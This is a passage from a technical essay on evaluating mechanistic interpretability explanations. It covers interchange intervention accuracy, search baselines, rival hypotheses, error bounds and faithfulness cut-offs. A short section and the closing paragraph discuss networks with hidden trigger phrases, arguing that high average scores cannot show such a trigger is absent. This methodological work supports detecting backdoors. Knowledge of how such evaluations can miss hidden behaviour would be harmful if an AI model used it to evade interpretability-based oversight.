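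Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the score training can account for. This control works well against very flexible maps, which scored so high on random Pythia models that a trained model could not do better. Makelov and colleagues randomised a single layer inside a trained network, which exposed the direction in layer 8. But a low score on a random network doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a parasite feature may use a steering direction that only training creates, such as one that adds 3 to a sum. The baseline for Alpaca, random directions in the trained network, shows what a swap does without a search. A search may score far higher than this baseline even for a false hypothesis.

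Testing on new inputs can reveal that a search has memorised its training pairs. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfitted when its training data contained few names, and a direction trained on one pair of facts may work for no other. But new inputs didn't reveal the problem with the direction in layer 8, which Makelov and colleagues tested on unseen names, places and sentence templates, or with the link between topic and sentiment. Both depend on the geometry of the layer, which is the same for new inputs.

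Rival algorithms are a better control if at least one of them is a hypothesis that nobody believes, and if each gets its own search with the same maps and the same amount of training data. The carry experiment is a good example. If the rivals score about as well as the favoured hypothesis, the test can't support that hypothesis, though it doesn't refute it. A large gap between the scores is encouraging, as it was for Alpaca, where the rejected algorithms scored much lower even after a search. But the gap depends on the rival, because a false hypothesis can also fail just because there is no suitable steering direction.

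Researchers can also report the best score for each level of map complexity. Sutter and colleagues (2025) give evidence that this is useful. On the "Mary and John" task, the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. A high score is therefore suspect if the trained network needs a very complex map to reach it, or a map as complex as the untrained network needs. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, a problem the paper calls the "non-linear representation dilemma". Counting parameters wouldn't have revealed the problem with the carry result, because the linear step adds only three numbers to a rotation of thousands of dimensions.

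### Low scores for correct explanations

A search can also make a correct hypothesis look wrong. Suppose three neurons each store the same fact, and the network follows the majority. If the researcher aligns the variable with only one neuron, swapping that neuron's value never changes the majority, so the score is no better than for a part of the network that has no effect on the output. Aligning the variable with all three neurons gives a perfect score.

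Wu and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the search for the order of the names in GPT-2 small. In layer 8, DAS scored 0 percent on each attention head alone, less than 20 percent on the two most important heads together, and about 48 percent on the combined output of all the heads. A researcher who tested the heads one by one would have rejected the hypothesis at every head. The score also depended on the method of swapping. When Wu and colleagues looked for the correct name in the values that the heads in a later layer pass on, swapping the whole vector scored 0 percent and DAS scored 13 percent.

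The result for the carry in Llama is harder to interpret. Rotations fail to align the carry, although Llama adds correctly. Finding an alignment with a more flexible map wouldn't by itself explain the failure, because such maps also find alignments for false hypotheses.

A positive control can at least show whether the search can succeed. The researcher runs the search with the same maps and the same amount of data on a variable that the network almost certainly uses, as Sutter and colleagues did with the grammatical number of the subject. If that search also fails, a low score for the hypothesis is only weak evidence against it.

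## How much error an explanation can tolerate

An explanation can pass all of these controls and still fail some of its swaps. Whether those failures matter depends on how the explanation will be used and what the measured error guarantees about the cases it will be used on.

### What a given error guarantees

A worst-case error of α gives the strongest guarantee, because the error is at most α for every allowed intervention, no matter how rare. The guarantee covers only those interventions, so if they are swaps between English sentences, it doesn't cover swaps that bring in French ones.

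A mean error of e guarantees less, only that errors of size β or more have probability at most e/β. Suppose an algorithm predicts the prices that a network outputs, with a mean error of 50 cents. Then at most 5 percent of the predictions are off by 10 dollars or more. The mean is the same whether 5 percent are off by 10 dollars and the rest are exact, or every prediction is off by 50 cents. If predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the mean error is the failure rate.

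The mean error also depends on the intervention distribution used in the test. Suppose the test draws intervention i with probability q(i), and someone later applies the explanation in a setting where the probability is q′(i). If no intervention is more than r times as likely as before, then

Σ q′(i) · d(i) ≤ r · Σ q(i) · d(i) = r · e

where d(i) is the error under intervention i, which is never negative. A failure rate of 5 percent can therefore become 50 percent if r is 10, and 100 percent if r is 20.

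The three-fact network reaches this limit. If the share of sources in which o3 is false rises from 10 to 90 percent, the hypothesis that site S carries the whole answer fails exactly nine times as often.

The factor r applies to swaps, and each swap involves two inputs. If some inputs become three times as common, both as bases and as sources, some pairs become nine times as common, and a failure rate of 5 percent can rise to 45 percent. If the new setting includes swaps that could not have appeared in the test, no value of r is large enough, and the test provides no guarantee for them. The robust error of Felekis and colleagues allows for some changes of this kind by using the error in the worst environment within a chosen distance.

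An average can also hide a group of cases in which the explanation always fails. If a class of swaps has a share w of the weight and the overall failure rate is e, the failure rate within the class can be as high as e/w. An IIA of 99 percent can therefore occur even if every swap fails in a class with 1 percent of the weight. To guarantee that at most 5 percent of the swaps in this class fail, the overall IIA would have to be at least 99.95 percent. By the 3/n rule, establishing this would take about 6,000 independent swaps without a failure. If the researcher knew that the class existed and drew all the swaps from it, about 60 would be enough.

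How much a class of inputs affects interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on how the explanation fails. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are unusual, and the base and source are sampled independently. An explanation that fails whenever the base or the source is unusual has an IIA of about 98 percent. If it fails only when both are unusual, its IIA is 99.99 percent, even though it is wrong about every swap between unusual inputs.

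### Four uses of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues argue that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation. They suggest that some kinds of input might require a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while errors matter less for others.

Someone who only wants to predict what a network will do on ordinary inputs needs high average agreement on those inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and can ignore swaps inside the network. LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, also ignores the inside of the network. It fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to a chosen one. Geiger and colleagues show that its score is a special case of approximate abstraction in which every tested intervention sets only the input. Two networks with the same behaviour get the same explanation from LIME, even if they compute their answers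 differently. This doesn't matter for prediction, but it means LIME can't show how a network reaches its answer. All four algorithms proposed for Alpaca likewise predict its ordinary answers equally well, including the two that Wu and colleagues rejected.

An explanation used to edit a network must be accurate for the changes the editor will make. The test should therefore write the same kinds of values into the same sites, and measure both whether the intended change happens and whether anything else changes. The cause and isolation scores of Huang and colleagues measure these separately, and an editor needs both to be high. If large mistakes are much worse than small ones, the editor also needs to measure the tail error. An edit that fails once in a thousand runs may be fine for a demonstration, but it would fail about a thousand times a day in a product that runs a million times a day.

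However, someone who only wants to change a model's answers can tolerate an explanation that is too inaccurate for a scientist studying how the model works. The directions that Sutter and colleagues found for the carry may not explain how Llama adds, but an editor could still use them to change its answers, after checking for side effects.

A researcher choosing between two algorithms needs swaps on which their predictions differ. If the predictions differ on 2 percent of swaps, the algorithms' IIAs can differ by at most 0.02, and only about 20 swaps in a random test of 1,000 will help the researcher choose. Testing only on swaps where the predictions differ makes far better use of the same computation. Neither algorithm has to score close to 1, because the researcher only needs to know which is closer to the truth.

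An explanation can tolerate the least error when it is used to rule out a rare behaviour. Suppose a network behaves well except on one input in a million, which contains a trigger phrase. An algorithm that ignores the trigger agrees with the network on 99.9999 percent of ordinary inputs, so its average score will look perfect. The explanation must hold in the worst case, and a random sample can't establish that. Researchers can search for counterexamples, which may refute the explanation but can't prove it. They can also prove a bound, as Gross and colleagues did for small transformers. For a network the size of a current language model, a high IIA on sampled inputs can't replace such a proof.

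### The missing rival

In the three-fact network, a score of 0.81 can look good or poor, depending on which other hypotheses a researcher tests. The table shows four hypotheses about S, each scored on all 64 swaps.

| Hypothesis about S | Swaps predicted correctly | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| It carries o3 | 64 | 1.00 |
| It carries the whole answer | 52 | 0.81 |
| It has no effect on the output | 40 | 0.63 |
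| It carries "o1 and o2" | 34 | 0.53 |

All 12 failures occur where the o3 hypothesis makes a different prediction, and that prediction is right every time. The failures are therefore evidence for the o3 hypothesis. A researcher who tested only the last three would miss this evidence and conclude that S carries the whole answer, and might dismiss the failures as noise.

If a rival hypothesis predicts every swap correctly, a hypothesis with an IIA of p disagrees with it on exactly 1 − p of the swaps. A score of 0.99 therefore limits how often the hypothesis and the true algorithm disagree on the tested swaps, but not how different the two algorithms are. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA ignores the algorithm's mechanisms and causal graph, so two algorithms with different internal steps get the same score if they predict the same outputs.

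How often two hypotheses disagree depends only on their algorithms and the choice of swaps, so researchers can calculate it before running the network. If the hypotheses disagree on a share D of the swaps, at most one can be right on each of those swaps, so at least one must score 1 − D/2 or less. A small D is a warning that the test can't separate them. For the two best hypotheses in the table, D is 12/64, or about 0.19.

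So a score misleads most when it is reported without a rival algorithm's score. Readers then have to guess whether the remaining error is noise or a pattern, since the bounds above limit its size but don't reveal its cause. Good rivals are hard to find, though. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that researchers propose candidate algorithms ad hoc, and often can't think of any plausible ones for complex tasks. They regard a good alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements an algorithm. They also cite earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, which found that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. An algorithm that beats every known rival may therefore still be wrong, though beating them is much better evidence than beating none.

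For circuits, the natural baseline is another circuit of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, also uses random baselines. It warns that a highly faithful circuit may be an artefact of the agents' reward, so it also checks whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the circuit contains the components that people had already identified. The last check is only possible for behaviours that somebody has already explained.

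Random circuits are easy to beat, since a random set of connections will rarely do the task at all. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) made a harder comparison, between circuits of equal size found by the same method for the same task, and found that the more faithful circuit did not always perform better on new data. In one setting, where ablation set values to zero, the more faithful circuit in a wrongly ranked pair performed 11.75 percentage points worse on average. This average covers only the pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly, so it does not measure how common wrong rankings are.

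Sun and Toneva instead compare two networks without specifying either one's algorithm. They create variants of each network by altering components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then test whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If they always are, the score is 0. If they are only half the time, the two networks can't be told apart and the score is 1.

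The first test used networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sorted the list and two relied on counting. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the "Mary and John" task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in the same family also share other things, such as training data, which may account for part of the similarity. The score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm.

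### The case for approximate explanations

Beckers and colleagues maintain that high-level models in science are generally approximate. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases, yet it has been very useful for understanding and controlling them. If the law is taken to describe only gases in equilibrium, its inaccuracy for a gas out of equilibrium doesn't count as an error. The paper's climate example is also approximate, because the high-level model that researchers learned from wind and temperature data did not meet the condition for exact abstraction.

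Geiger and colleagues connect abstraction with the stability of a cause, an idea discussed by the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A cause is stable if it reliably produces its effect when background conditions change. Dropping a variable from a model without any error requires perfect stability, since the dropped variable must never make a difference. In an approximate abstraction, the dropped variables can make a small difference, or make a difference rarely. In the three-fact network, changing the value at S changes the output on six of the eight inputs. On the other two, "o1 and o2" is true and the output stays true. The claim that S determines the answer is therefore stable across three quarters of the inputs.

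The other idea is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. Stephen Yablo's example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks at a crimson card because the card is crimson would be misleading, since it would also peck at a scarlet one.

Suppose a researcher nevertheless believes that only crimson matters, and tests the bird with cards that are 50 percent crimson, 49 percent blue and 1 percent scarlet. The predictions are right 99 percent of the time, failing only on the scarlet cards. The rival hypothesis, that the bird pecks at any shade of red, is always right. The crimson hypothesis is nearly as good for predicting what the bird will do with this pack. But someone who repaints the crimson cards scarlet to stop the pecking will fail every time, because the crimson hypothesis groups scarlet cards with blue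 ones, which have a different effect.

The comparison with the gas law only partly supports approximate explanations of networks. Physicists know that the law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, so they can avoid using it there. Researchers can't do the same with an explanation that has an IIA of 0.9 unless they also identify the inputs on which it holds. Some of the mismatch between a gas and the law may also come from the instruments, whereas a network's activations are known exactly, so Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers can apply the strictest tests to claims about networks. If a network runs without randomness, every failed swap reflects a real difference between the network and the hypothesis, so noise can't explain it.

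The error is justified because it allows a simpler explanation. A network's own weights predict every swap perfectly but explain nothing. Geiger and colleagues want faithfulness to come in degrees because an all-or-nothing definition is less useful in practice. They also hope that a common framework will make methods easier to compare. These aims conflict, because scores adapted to particular uses can't be compared with each other, while a single shared score will suit some uses badly.

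Li and colleagues are more sceptical about how much a single number can show. In their view, a near-perfect IIA means the hypothesis may already be adequate, a score at chance means the alignment is probably uninformative, and anything in between needs further investigation. Their site in GPT-2 small scored 0.78, which falls in this middle range.

They are right about the middle of the range, though a middling score does show how many of the tested swaps failed, but not which ones or why. Scores at the ends of the range are less reliable than their summary suggests. A search can reach a near-perfect score for a false hypothesis, as it did for the carry, and can miss the right site for a true one. Li and colleagues call the overall IIA a preliminary signal at this stage.

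### Cut-offs in recent papers

Some researchers don't specify how much error is acceptable. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but several recent papers have replaced this yes-or-no judgement with a continuous score. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) and Mueller and colleagues both define IIA as the degree to which an algorithm faithfully abstracts a network, and count each successful swap as evidence. Geiger and colleagues include a cut-off η in their definition but don't recommend a value. Leaving the value open is reasonable for a general theory or a benchmark, but readers then have to decide how much error to accept, and they usually know less about the test than the people who ran it.

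Li and colleagues set a cut-off of 98 percent density for their groups of inputs. They chose this over 100 percent so that the search takes less computation and a few failed swaps don't break up an otherwise coherent group. These are good reasons to allow some failures, but they would support 95 or 99 percent just as well, and Li and colleagues used 98 percent in all their experiments.

The 2 percent allowance is also larger than it looks. A group of 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs, so 398 of them may fail. Two inputs that are interchangeable with no other member cause only 397 failures, so a group can contain both and still meet the requirement. The greedy search is likely to use up much of this allowance.

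Researchers commonly require a circuit to recover at least 85 percent of the full network's performance. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports results for five cut-offs instead of a single arbitrary one, but treats anything below 85 percent as too unlike the full network to count as a circuit. The table gives the paper's full comparison of the ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

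| Share of performance to recover | Connections needed after ordinary training | Connections needed after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | fewer | more |
| 80% and 85% | same | same |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which network has the simpler circuit depends on whether the threshold is 70 or 90 percent. The area under the whole curve is another way to compare them, and it favours ordinary training by 0.87 to 0.60. The paper explains that this area measures how much incomplete circuits recover, not how many connections a faithful circuit needs. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on the 85 percent threshold, which rests on a judgment about what deserves to be called a circuit. Someone who wanted to delete the rest of the network might find even 95 percent far too low.

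A better-founded cut-off is based on the failure rate that the intended use can tolerate. Suppose a team wants to make an edit to a network that fails in at most 1 percent of uses, and expects some kinds of swap to be up to five times as common in use as in the test. By the reweighting bound, the failure rate in the test must then be at most 0.2 percent, so the IIA must be at least 0.998. About 1,500 independent swaps without a failure would establish this with 95 percent confidence. An IIA of 0.98 would only guarantee a failure rate of at most 10 percent in use.

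The calculation may also give a lower cut-off. A researcher deciding which of several hypotheses to investigate next loses little by following up a wrong one, so an IIA of 0.7 may be enough if the rivals score 0.5 on the same swaps. Using the same explanation to show that a network has no hidden trigger would require a proof that covers every input on which the trigger could appear, and even a high average score can't replace it.
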